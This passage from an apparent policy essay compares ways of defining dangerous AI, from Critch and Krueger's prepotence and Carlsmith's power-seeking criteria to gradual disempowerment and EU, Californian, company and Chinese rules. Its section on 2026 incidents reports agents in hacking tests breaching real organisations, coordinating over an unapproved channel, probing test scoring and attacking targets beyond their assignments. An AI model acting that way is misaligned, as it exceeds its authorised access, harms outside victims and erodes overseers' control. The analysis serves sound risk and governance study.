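Surveillance requires even less general ability. A program that recognises faces can help the police follow a dissident through a city without understanding the dissident's beliefs. Before today's language models existed, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone wrote that widespread surveillance was already possible for anyone with enough money.

General models could remove a different limit, the number of people needed to make sense of the data a state collects. Suppose a city of a million people sends 50 million messages a day. If a police officer takes ten seconds to read each one, reading them all would take more than 17,000 officers working eight-hour shifts. A language model could do the first reading and pass on only the suspicious messages, and it would not have to be good at science or planning.

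It is harder to say whether anyone could reverse the effects. A new government could take down the cameras and delete the records, but surveillance can help a regime find and arrest the people who would otherwise replace it. The outcome depends largely on politics, as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argued. Evidence from countries that already use such systems would be needed to show how often surveillance has kept a regime in power this way.

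### Catastrophe and transformation

An AI-assisted attack could kill millions of people and still not be transformative in Karnofsky's sense. By Open Philanthropy's measures, even the Black Death was a far smaller change than the industrial revolution.

| Field | Source of the ability | How far the change could reach | Could people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Specialised design models, which general models are learning to operate | Narrow if it mainly changes biological security; radical if a pandemic destroyed civilisation | No |
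| Cyber attack | General models | Narrow, unless essential services failed for a long time | Mostly, by repairing systems and fixing flaws |
| Persuasion | General models, or small ones with special training | Below the narrow level on present evidence | Mostly, since the effects fade |
| Surveillance | Specialised recognition systems, with general models to read text | Narrow, or broader if it entrenched authoritarian rule | Depends on politics |

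An ability in biology could most directly cause a change as large as the industrial revolution, because a virus can spread without further help from its maker. Software is easier to repair. Carlini and colleagues expect powerful models to benefit defenders more than attackers in the long run, as earlier tools for finding flaws did, though they think attackers could have the advantage during the transition. Although persuasion fades within months, it could have permanent effects if it changed the outcome of a decision that is hard to undo, such as a vote on a new constitution.

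The single-field argument is therefore stronger as an argument about catastrophe than about transformation. This hardly weakens the case for precautions, because an attack that kills millions is worth preventing even if it doesn't change society as much as the industrial revolution did.

### General models and the AGI alarm

The 2026 evidence also supports an objection to the argument. The most striking results in computer security and persuasion came from general models, as did much of the new evidence in biology. If Anthropic is right, Mythos's most dangerous skill was a by-product of general progress, and someone who had spent the previous few years watching for an AI that was superhuman in only one field would have been watching the wrong systems.

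This is a good reason to watch general models, but not to wait for AGI. GPT-5.5 took over AISI's simulated company network in three of ten attempts and, that same spring, scored less than 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Even if ARC Prize's software understated its ability, as OpenAI argued about a later model, an official relying on that benchmark to detect AGI would have had no warning that the model could attack networks. The third premise, that a dangerous ability can precede AGI, therefore still holds despite the objection, at least on ARC Prize's definition of AGI.

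Officials can still use general ability to decide which models to test first, but they would need another way to find specialised biological models. Since one version of Mythos did much better than another, testers would also have to repeat the tests in each dangerous field when a developer updates a model.

Tests in individual fields also have problems. The biology trial suggests that high scores on computer-based tests can overstate how much a model helps in a laboratory. Refusals can hide ability, as with the seven models that refused to take part in Cai and colleagues' test, so testers may need a developer's help to switch off the safeguards. Testers must also think of a dangerous field before they can test for it. A general measure might at least prompt them to look more closely at a model whose most dangerous skill nobody anticipated.

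AISI told the models to attack its simulated networks and gave them the access they needed. Its results are good evidence of what someone with harmful intentions could do with such a model, but they don't show whether a model would attack anything without being told to.

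## Autonomy and loss of human control

When someone tells a model to attack a computer network, people can treat the danger much like that of other weapons. If the model attacks without being asked, the people in charge of it may also have trouble stopping it. Some researchers would centre concern about AI on this problem. They think it matters less how general or human-like a system is than whether people can still halt it, correct it or undo what it has done.

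Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts an AI that has plans of its own with a nuclear accident. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't resist the cleanup, as such an AI might. An AI that did not seek power could still do great harm, but Carlsmith thinks people would probably contain it before it threatened humanity as a whole, because it would not resist them.

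### Prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, call an AI system or technology "prepotent" if its deployment would meet two conditions:

- It would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
- No group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if everyone in the group agreed to try.

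The first condition roughly matches Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, so prepotent AI is transformative AI that people cannot stop. The second condition is very demanding, because the technology must be unstoppable even if everyone agrees to stop it. Steam engines in 1850 would not have met it, since people could have switched them all off by agreement, whatever the consequences.

The word "system" here covers any collection of automated decision-makers, whether or not they cooperate, so many narrow programs could be prepotent together. Critch and Krueger list three abilities, any of which might be enough:

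- **Technological autonomy.** The AI does new scientific and engineering work better than the world's top experts combined. It might build a prepotent system, or expand its own activities as human industry has expanded at the expense of other animals.
- **Fast replication.** The AI copies itself and uses up the Earth's resources too quickly for people to intervene.
- **Social skill.** The AI manipulates nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually.

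They illustrate fast replication with a virus that kills a large organism by taking its cells apart to make more viruses. The virus only has to solve one specific problem, getting past the immune system, and it is not more intelligent than its host in any ordinary sense.

The comparison with a virus shows that a narrow ability can defeat a far more capable opponent, but a virus gets everything it needs from its host's cells. A program can likewise copy itself onto existing computers, but to consume the Earth's resources it would also need mines, factories and power stations, which take a wide range of skills to run. Technological autonomy requires an even wider range, since it means outdoing all the best researchers combined.

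As an example of the power of social skill, Critch and Krueger cite how one man, Hitler, helped bring about the Holocaust through his highly influential words. But he also had a party, an army and a police force to carry out his orders. An AI with only words would first have to win a similar following, and AI's measured effects on political opinion mostly fade within months.

Critch and Krueger advise against starting from superintelligence. The concept makes it easier to argue that AI could threaten humanity in principle, but it includes many abilities that a dangerous system would not need. It also seems to them that Bostrom assumes AI will behave like a rational agent when he argues that superintelligence would be unstoppable. They would rather look for the smallest sets of abilities that could be enough to threaten humanity, which they call "minimum viable existential risks".

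A prepotent AI could kill everyone without being hostile. People need air, water, food and moderate temperatures, while machines can work under the ocean or on Mars. A global change that nobody could stop might eventually push one of these conditions outside the range people can survive. Critch and Krueger compare an arbitrary prepotent AI to an arbitrary planet, which would almost certainly be uninhabitable. However, developers would not pick a system at random, and they accept that the odds depend on how much care developers take.

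Prepotence is a clear concept but hard to use as a practical test. Releasing a system and trying to stop it is not a safe way to find out whether it is unstoppable, and a system may become prepotent only after its release. The definition also leaves out an important kind of failure. Suppose every government wanted to shut down its dangerous AI systems but feared that its rivals would keep theirs running. The governments could stop the systems by acting together, so the systems would not be prepotent, but they might keep running anyway.

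### Planning, generality and access

Carlsmith starts from the properties of the AI instead of the outcome. He considers systems that meet three conditions:

1. *Advanced capability.* The system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, hacking, political strategy or persuasion.
2. *Agentic planning.* It makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world.
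3. *Strategic awareness.* Its model is good enough to predict what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

None of these requires AGI or human-level ability at every task. AlphaGo plans, but it models only the Go board, so it lacks strategic awareness. A strategically aware system could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use that prediction in its plans.

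Carlsmith chose these conditions to be closer to necessary than sufficient. He gave a 65% chance that such systems would be possible and affordable by 2070, but only about a 5% chance that they would cause an existential catastrophe by then. This implies that, if they were possible and affordable, he saw about an 8% chance that all the remaining steps would occur, such as developers failing to control the systems' objectives. In 2022 he raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

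In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) doubts that pursuing a goal leads so readily to seeking power. An AI might plan strategy for a supermarket chain, as a competent manager would, without looking for every possible way to increase its influence. She also argues that companies would have reason to avoid systems that pursued goals too single-mindedly, because these would often do things their users did not want. This incentive makes power-seeking less likely, but a company might discover that a system is too single-minded only after deploying it.

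In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) puts generality back among the main concerns. He dislikes the phrase "human-level", partly because people differ enormously in ability. He sees the danger in the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, which he says only humans have at present.

Aguirre includes generality because it makes AI harder to control. A chess program may make moves that no human could predict, but it will only play chess. A general model can also surprise its developers with the kinds of things it does, so they have more trouble deciding in advance what to guard against. He wants companies to build powerful tools that people can reliably control and that don't combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. But a rule that applied only to systems with all three would miss a simple program that copies itself too fast to stop.

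In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade agents from 0 to 5 on autonomy, generality, the complexity of the goals they can pursue, and "efficacy", rather than defining a single danger zone. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter to people. An AI that recommends trades has less efficacy than one that can carry out trades worth millions of dollars, even if both use the same model.

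| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The Waymo car scores highest for autonomy and efficacy but is less general than either language model. A regulator who looked only at generality would pay more attention to the chatbot than to the car, even though only the car can physically hit someone.

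Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale for efficacy fits modern software less well. They divide an agent's surroundings into simulated, "mediated" and physical, and in mediated surroundings the agent affects the real world only through people. A program that moves money or data without a person in between doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, although it can do a lot of damage.

### An oracle, an office agent and a trading program

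Three hypothetical systems show how the criteria differ. An oracle answers any question better than human experts but takes no other action. An office agent works unsupervised for weeks at the level of an average employee. A trading program beats every human trader and places its own orders.

| Approach | Oracle | Office agent | Trading program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch and Krueger | Prepotent if its answers set off changes nobody could stop | Not prepotent by itself | Not prepotent, since people could close the markets |
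| Carlsmith | Included if it chooses answers to further its own plans and understands power | Excluded, unless many copies together beat the best humans | Excluded, since it understands only markets |
| Aguirre | Outside the danger zone, since it does not act independently | Outside, since its ability is too low | Outside, since it is narrow |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Low autonomy, high generality | High autonomy, fairly high generality | High autonomy, low generality |

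The approaches disagree most about the oracle, a system that only answers questions. An oracle with a hidden aim could steer the people who relied on its advice, even though a company might consider it safe because it can only produce text. Carlsmith therefore allows that such a system can be an agent. His criteria handle this case better than Aguirre's but are harder to apply, because an inspector can check an AI's permissions much more easily than its reasons for giving a particular answer.

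The office agent is less worrying on its own because long plans require reliability. Aguirre calculates that an agent which gets each step right 97% of the time will complete a twenty-step task about half the time. Its failures would give people chances to notice what it was doing. A million such agents would be more worrying, particularly if they shared what they learned.

A trading program might bankrupt thousands of people in an afternoon, but it would meet none of the criteria for loss of control, because people could still close the markets and switch it off. Anyone concerned only with loss of control would have to leave such harms to other rules.

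### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote AI Snake Oil, distinguish between an AI's capability and its power. They argue that people can choose to keep even a very capable AI as a tool under human oversight, because people design the environment in which it works. They therefore reject the idea that AI will reach a critical point beyond which people cannot stay in control. They expect businesses to have strong reasons not to deploy AI without adequate oversight, and want regulation to reinforce those reasons where necessary.

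Grace further supports this view by comparing a genius in the Stone Age, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average American today, who can order drinks from across the oceans. The American's advantage comes from living in a rich and well-organised society. An AI's power would likewise depend on the money, rights and positions that people let it have, and its owners might keep everything it earned.

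But some capabilities could let an AI gain power that nobody meant to give it. A skilled hacker can get into a system without the owner's permission, and a skilled manipulator can talk people into giving permission. Grace herself expects AI to be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating, which would help it use whatever access it had. Many companies and governments also decide separately whether to withhold power from AI, and any of them might choose to grant it.

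### Agents that reached real systems in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

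OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not realize until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Even after the attack, a person spending ten seconds on each message or file would have needed nearly 200 hours to review them all.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic lost track of its agents. At the end of July, it disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during tests it had misconfigured. The Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reports that the cases went back to April and malicious software from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems.

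These incidents count against the simplest version of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim. OpenAI did not choose to give its agents access to Hugging Face. An agent in a closed test environment has low or moderate efficacy on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, but that score is reliable only if the barriers around the environment are. An agent that gets better at breaking into computers can use that skill to gain more power.

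A more careful version of the claim still holds, because people had given the agents their tools, computing power and hacking tasks, and better barriers might have prevented the breaches. People could also take that power away. OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it identified them, and paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It paused more work in September, after another agent reached an outside chatbot despite restrictions on its internet access. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

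These decisions fit Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that companies have reasons not to deploy agents they can't control. But the breaches took place during testing, and a company may be careless with agents it runs internally even if it is cautious about selling them. The victims had not agreed to take part in the tests.

The incidents also show that an AI with autonomy and skill in one field can act beyond its instructions and cause harm without being AGI, at least as ARC Prize defines the term. Opus 4.7, for example, was among the models that scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 that spring.

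They are much weaker evidence about takeover. The agents were already taking hacking tests, so they did not start hacking unprompted, although they did attack targets without permission. METR thought the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to understand how the test's scoring worked. This partly fits Carlsmith's theory that access and resources are useful for almost any goal, even a modest one. But a takeover would require agents to keep what they had gained while people tried to remove them, and a single break-in does not show that they could or would.

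How often agents exceed their instructions may be a more useful measure than whether they ever do. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's filters for hacking requests switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Greater skill could account for some of that increase, because the figures exclude failed attempts.

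### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any break-in or takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that many ordinary AI systems could together remove human influence, even if none of them sought power. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today. This is partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work and thought.
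2. If AI does the work better or more cheaply, the institutions will need people less and have less reason to serve them.
3. Companies and governments that keep people in charge will fall behind those that hand decisions to AI.
4. Losses in one area will spread to others. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which will help them replace more people.
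5. Eventually people will be unable to command resources or influence what happens, and may even struggle to meet their basic needs.

In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Businesses therefore need people as workers and customers. Governments depend on people too, because they tax what people earn. A state that raised most of its money by taxing AI companies would have less to lose by ignoring its citizens.

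People might not notice the change while they were getting richer. If the economy grew tenfold while labour's share of income fell from 60% to 10%, total wages would still rise by two thirds. Kulveit and colleagues call this combination of rising wages and a shrinking share "relative disempowerment". In the more extreme case, "absolute disempowerment", AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many could no longer afford necessities.

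This argument requires AI to be useful across most of society, but many separate systems could provide that breadth, as in Drexler's services. It also requires AI to have less autonomy than a takeover would. An obedient AI that made better investment decisions than a human manager could contribute to the loss of human control simply because its employer stopped consulting the manager.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat technology as the force that drives history, include only feedback that makes the problem worse, and leave out people's reactions. People who feared losing their influence might organise, strike, vote for restrictions or refuse to use AI, and any of these could slow or reverse the process. Borrowing an image from a historian of warfare, he compares technology to a door that inventors may open but that people can decide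 whether to go through.

Expectations can also change the outcome before AI does. Jedlička thinks that the mere anticipation of very advanced AI could set off major social conflict, in the same way that a bank can fail because enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. If he is right, a smooth decline is less likely, but the conflict could itself do serious damage.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They expect people to have trouble coordinating because the companies that gain from AI will also gain influence over politics and culture. The disagreement is largely about timing. Strikes and consumer boycotts work because companies need workers and customers. People have a good chance of changing course if they resist while their work and spending still matter, but these methods will be much less effective if they wait until AI has replaced most of them.

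Another objection is that AI systems have owners. If the owners keep the profits and give the orders, power has passed from many people to a few, but humanity has not lost it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI systems may work too fast, and on too large and complex a scale, for anyone to oversee closely, so even the owners might control them only in name. That depends on how much the owners delegate, and Grace notes that they have reason to be careful with systems they don't trust. Still, whether the owners or their machines make the decisions might matter little to a citizen with no shares and no bargaining power.

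Labour's share of income stayed near 60% through a century of automation, which is also some reason to doubt that AI will cause it to fall. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex work, whereas AI may do the complex work as well. This is a reasonable prediction, but the fall they predict has not happened yet.

Testing individual models would not be enough to detect a loss of human control, because every AI system in a country could pass tests for safety and obedience while the country's institutions came to depend on people less each year. Officials would also have to monitor the institutions themselves, for example by tracking labour's share of income, where governments get their revenue and how many important decisions still require a person's approval.

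## The properties that laws and company policies use

Most existing rules apply to individual models or services, not to a country's institutions, so lawmakers and companies have had to decide which properties make an AI subject to the rules. The European Union and California start with how general a model is. AI companies' own safety policies mostly start with individual dangerous abilities, while China has separate rules for services that behave like people.

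### General-purpose models in EU law

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", regardless of how its developer sells it. The developer must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

The Act itself gives no test for generality. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that listing every ability such a model must have would not be feasible. The Commission instead presumes that a model is general-purpose if it meets two conditions:

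- Training it took more than 10^23 operations.
- It can generate text, speech, images from text or video from text.

The Commission allows exceptions for models that meet both conditions and for models that don't. In the guidelines' example, a chess model trained with 10^24 operations, ten times the threshold, is not general-purpose because it generates none of these things. A speech-transcription model trained with the same amount of compute meets both conditions but is not general-purpose either, because it does only one job. The Commission therefore uses compute to identify models that may be general-purpose, then classifies them by the range of tasks they can do.

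Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the draft guidelines set the threshold at 10^22. The Commission raised it because the smaller models it had used as examples came from academics and other non-commercial researchers. Even so, The Stack reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the final threshold and another 126 that might exceed it.

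The EU AI Act places further duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". They must test these models for dangers, reduce any they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The category covers models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and *Article 51* presumes that it includes any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A developer can dispute this but must supply the evidence, and the European Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason for exemption. The Commission can also add general-purpose models below the threshold.

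The Commission expects the level of the "most advanced models" to rise over time. This keeps the number of regulated models manageable, but a model's skills do not become less dangerous when newer models surpass it. A model that could help someone make a virus in 2026 could still do so in 2028, when it might be far behind the most advanced models.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only a year later. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The EU had postponed many of the Act's other duties in July, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) confirms that the duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule.

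### Why lawmakers use training compute

For a language model, developers can estimate training compute in advance with a common approximation:

Training compute = 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or parts of words in its training data. Training a model with one billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^23 operations.

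Developers must reserve large numbers of chips before a big training run, so they know in advance roughly how much compute they will use. The EU requires them to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations, even if training has not finished. Nobody could report the finished model's score on a virology test that early. Still, the Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and is looking for other criteria.

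A dangerous model may fall below the compute threshold. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German trade article, argues that an efficiently designed model can have more dangerous abilities than an inefficient one trained with more compute. Persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues support this, since a change in final training increased one model's persuasiveness by more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in compute.

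Companies can also add abilities to a model that someone else has trained. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company doing this takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original training took 3 × 10^24 operations, another company could use almost 10^24 more to teach the model about viruses without taking on those duties, although that is nearly ten times the threshold for a new model.

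The threshold for systemic risk increasingly covers models that are no longer exceptional. Digital Magazin cites an estimate from Austria's regulator that Meta's Llama 3 405B, released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

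Raising the compute threshold to 10^26 would exempt Llama. It would also exempt dangerous models of similar size unless the Commission added them individually, which would require good criteria for choosing them. But LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that prioritizes reviewing the compute threshold and postpones work on the systemic-risk criteria.

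### California's frontier models

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also begins with generality. It defines a "foundation model" as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The total includes any later training by the same developer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the bill as the first US state law specifically about the safety and transparency of frontier AI.

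Although generality and compute determine which models the law covers, its definition of danger refers to particular abilities and to autonomy. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve at least one of the following:

- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
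- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. By comparison, the EU's maximum fine for a company with revenue of €20 billion would be €600 million.

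California's lawmakers recognised that their definition might miss dangerous models. They wrote in the bill that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and require further legislation. From 2027, state officials must review the definitions every year. They must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, whether outsiders can verify this, and how simple the definitions are to apply. All three considerations favour a definition based on compute, and none directly concerns how dangerous a model is.

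The law leaves much of that judgement to the companies. A large developer must set its own thresholds for dangerous abilities, and the state can penalise it for not following its own plan.

### Company thresholds for single abilities

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its version of April 2025, sets two levels of concern in each of three fields:

| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives meaningful help to someone with basic training in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat |
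| Cybersecurity | Removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Finds and exploits serious unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by achieving a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

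A model can reach any of these levels without being AGI. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, which it did as a precaution. In September, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities. The cyber threshold led OpenAI to restrict access while people were still arguing about whether Astra was AGI.

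The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. An AI reaches one of the research levels if it could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at a similar cost. Anthropic's policy treats help with known biological and chemical weapons separately from help with new ones. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic stated that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed the threshold for new weapons.

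The companies measure automated research differently. Anthropic's threshold is roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress, which is why METR's figure of 1.97 mattered so much. A model could double the pace without reaching Google's level for full automation if people still chose the research questions.

A company can also change its own policy. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. California requires large developers to publish and justify a major change within 30 days, but does not forbid them from loosening their commitments.

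Governments have also based rules on single abilities, though only indirectly. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, without requiring anyone to test their abilities first. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

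### China's rules on human-like services

Five Chinese government bodies issued rules on human-like AI services on 10 April 2026, according to Latham & Watkins, and the rules took effect on 15 July. AI Spectrum India reported that the draft applied to services that simulate human personality traits and provide emotional interaction. Tech Jack Solutions' *China Sets July 15 Deadline for Companion AI Compliance* reports that the final version covers only services offering sustained emotional interaction and excludes customer-service bots and productivity tools.

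This trigger concerns outward behaviour, so it has little to do with how capable a model is. The final rules, as Tech Jack Solutions describes them, might cover even a very simple program if people used it for lasting companionship.

The duties in China's rules for humanized AI services fit the harm the rules address. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*, providers must give users a convenient way to leave, promptly identify risks to users' safety, and take emergency measures. Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that providers are liable for violations.

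### Rules named for AGI or superintelligence

Some agreements and proposals refer to a level that AI has not yet clearly reached. The best-known example is the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early investor, which made some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. METR notes that one reported definition was the ability to generate $100 billion in profits. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but it is a poor measure of ability or danger. A company might earn that much from a narrow system that places advertisements, or earn nothing from a far more capable system that it gives away.

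In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. This would have removed OpenAI's power to decide a question in which it had a large financial interest. But the panel would still have needed a definition of AGI, and experts who disagreed about Astra might have disagreed just as much on the panel.

That same month, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. Such a ban has to take effect before superintelligence exists, since people might be unable to control a system by the time they recognised it as superintelligent. Governments would therefore need some earlier sign to act on.

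Aguirre proposes legal limits on the compute used to train AI and the compute used to run it, which governments could enforce through the few companies that make specialised chips. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, meaning that they would have to pay even if they had taken reasonable care. Developers of more limited systems would have some protection from this liability, which would give developers a reason to build those instead.

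An agreement's name can also be more ambitious than its commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. None of these measures appears to depend on identifying superintelligence, so companies can begin immediately.

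Earlier that month, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had focused on a process, recursive self-improvement, instead of a level. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* claimed that this process "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress between companies and seeking global cooperation. The evaluators could examine companies' private records of how much research AI is doing. Because competitors who agree to slow down may break competition law, he also wanted an exemption for coordination on safety. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that much of what Amodei wanted had been law in Europe since August 2025, which Amodei did not mention.

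Amodei's focus has a practical advantage over a focus on AGI, because people can measure the pace of research without agreeing on what counts as general intelligence. However, evaluators would still need to agree on how much acceleration is too much, and measurements so far vary widely depending on the method.

### Four systems under four rules

Four hypothetical systems show what these choices mean in practice. Assume that each is available in all three jurisdictions and that the 2023 order is still in force.

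- A company with several billion dollars in revenue trains a large language model with 3 × 10^26 operations.
- A university spin-off trains a biology model only on genetic sequences, with 10^24 operations.
- A small company turns another developer's language model, which took 5 × 10^23 operations to train, into a companion chatbot with very little extra training.
- A coding agent uses the large language model, has access to software tools and works for days without supervision.

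| System | EU rules on general-purpose models | California's SB 53 | US order of 2023 | China's rules on human-like services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large language model | Caught, with systemic-risk duties | Caught | Caught | Missed, unless sold as a companion |
| Biology model | Missed: too narrow | Missed: too narrow and below 10^26 | Caught: above 10^23 | Missed: no emotional interaction |
| Companion chatbot | Only the original model is caught | Missed: below 10^26 | Missed: below 10^26 | Caught |
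| Coding agent | Caught through its model | Caught through its model | Caught through its model | Missed: a productivity tool |

Only the rescinded order would have covered the biology model. The EU could not add the model to its systemic-risk list, which is only for general-purpose models. Even if an official decided that a string of genetic letters counted as text, the model would still be too narrow to qualify. The spin-off might also lack a safety policy like those of the large AI companies.

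The companion's developer has no duties under the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models because it barely changed the original model. Another part of the Act requires the developer to tell users that they are dealing with an AI. This helps prevent deception, but people can still become attached to a program they know is an AI.

The coding agent is covered only because of the model it uses. It could act on its own for days, while the same model in a chat window would wait for each question, but both would get the same result under all three Western tests. If the agent used a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, California's law would not cover it, however independently it could act. Autonomy does matter once a model is covered. For instance, California requires large developers to assess whether a model used inside the company might get around human oversight.

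### General and specific triggers

The best argument for general triggers is that lawmakers cannot list every dangerous ability in advance. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a general model to a powerful jet engine that could go into many kinds of aircraft, civilian or military. Regulators can examine the engine before anyone knows what it will power. The article's example is Claude Mythos, whose skill at hacking seems to have come from broader abilities. The example is imperfect because OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had hacking on their lists of dangerous abilities, and the surprise was how quickly the skill improved.

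General triggers based on compute are also simple and fairly hard to evade. A company can't train one of the largest models without an enormous number of chips, and buying and powering them leaves records. A company can evade these triggers more easily if it starts with someone else's model, as the EU's one-third rule shows.

Specific triggers are closer to the harm, so they make it clearer what to do. When OpenAI decided that Astra had reached its Critical level in cybersecurity, restricting the model's cyber abilities was an obvious response. Passing 10^25 operations gives an official a reason to examine the model, but not to restrict any particular use.

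But applying specific triggers requires testing by skilled people. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before it gained its new powers. If 30 models passed the threshold and each needed tests in four fields, the unit would have to run 120 sets of tests, more than three per person, and repeat many of them whenever developers updated their models.

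The EU and California have tried to combine the two approaches by using generality and compute to select models, then requiring their developers to look for particular dangers. This saves work, but a specialised biology model is never selected, so its developer doesn't have to look for those dangers. The 2023 order included a simple remedy, which was a separate and much lower compute threshold for models trained on biological data.

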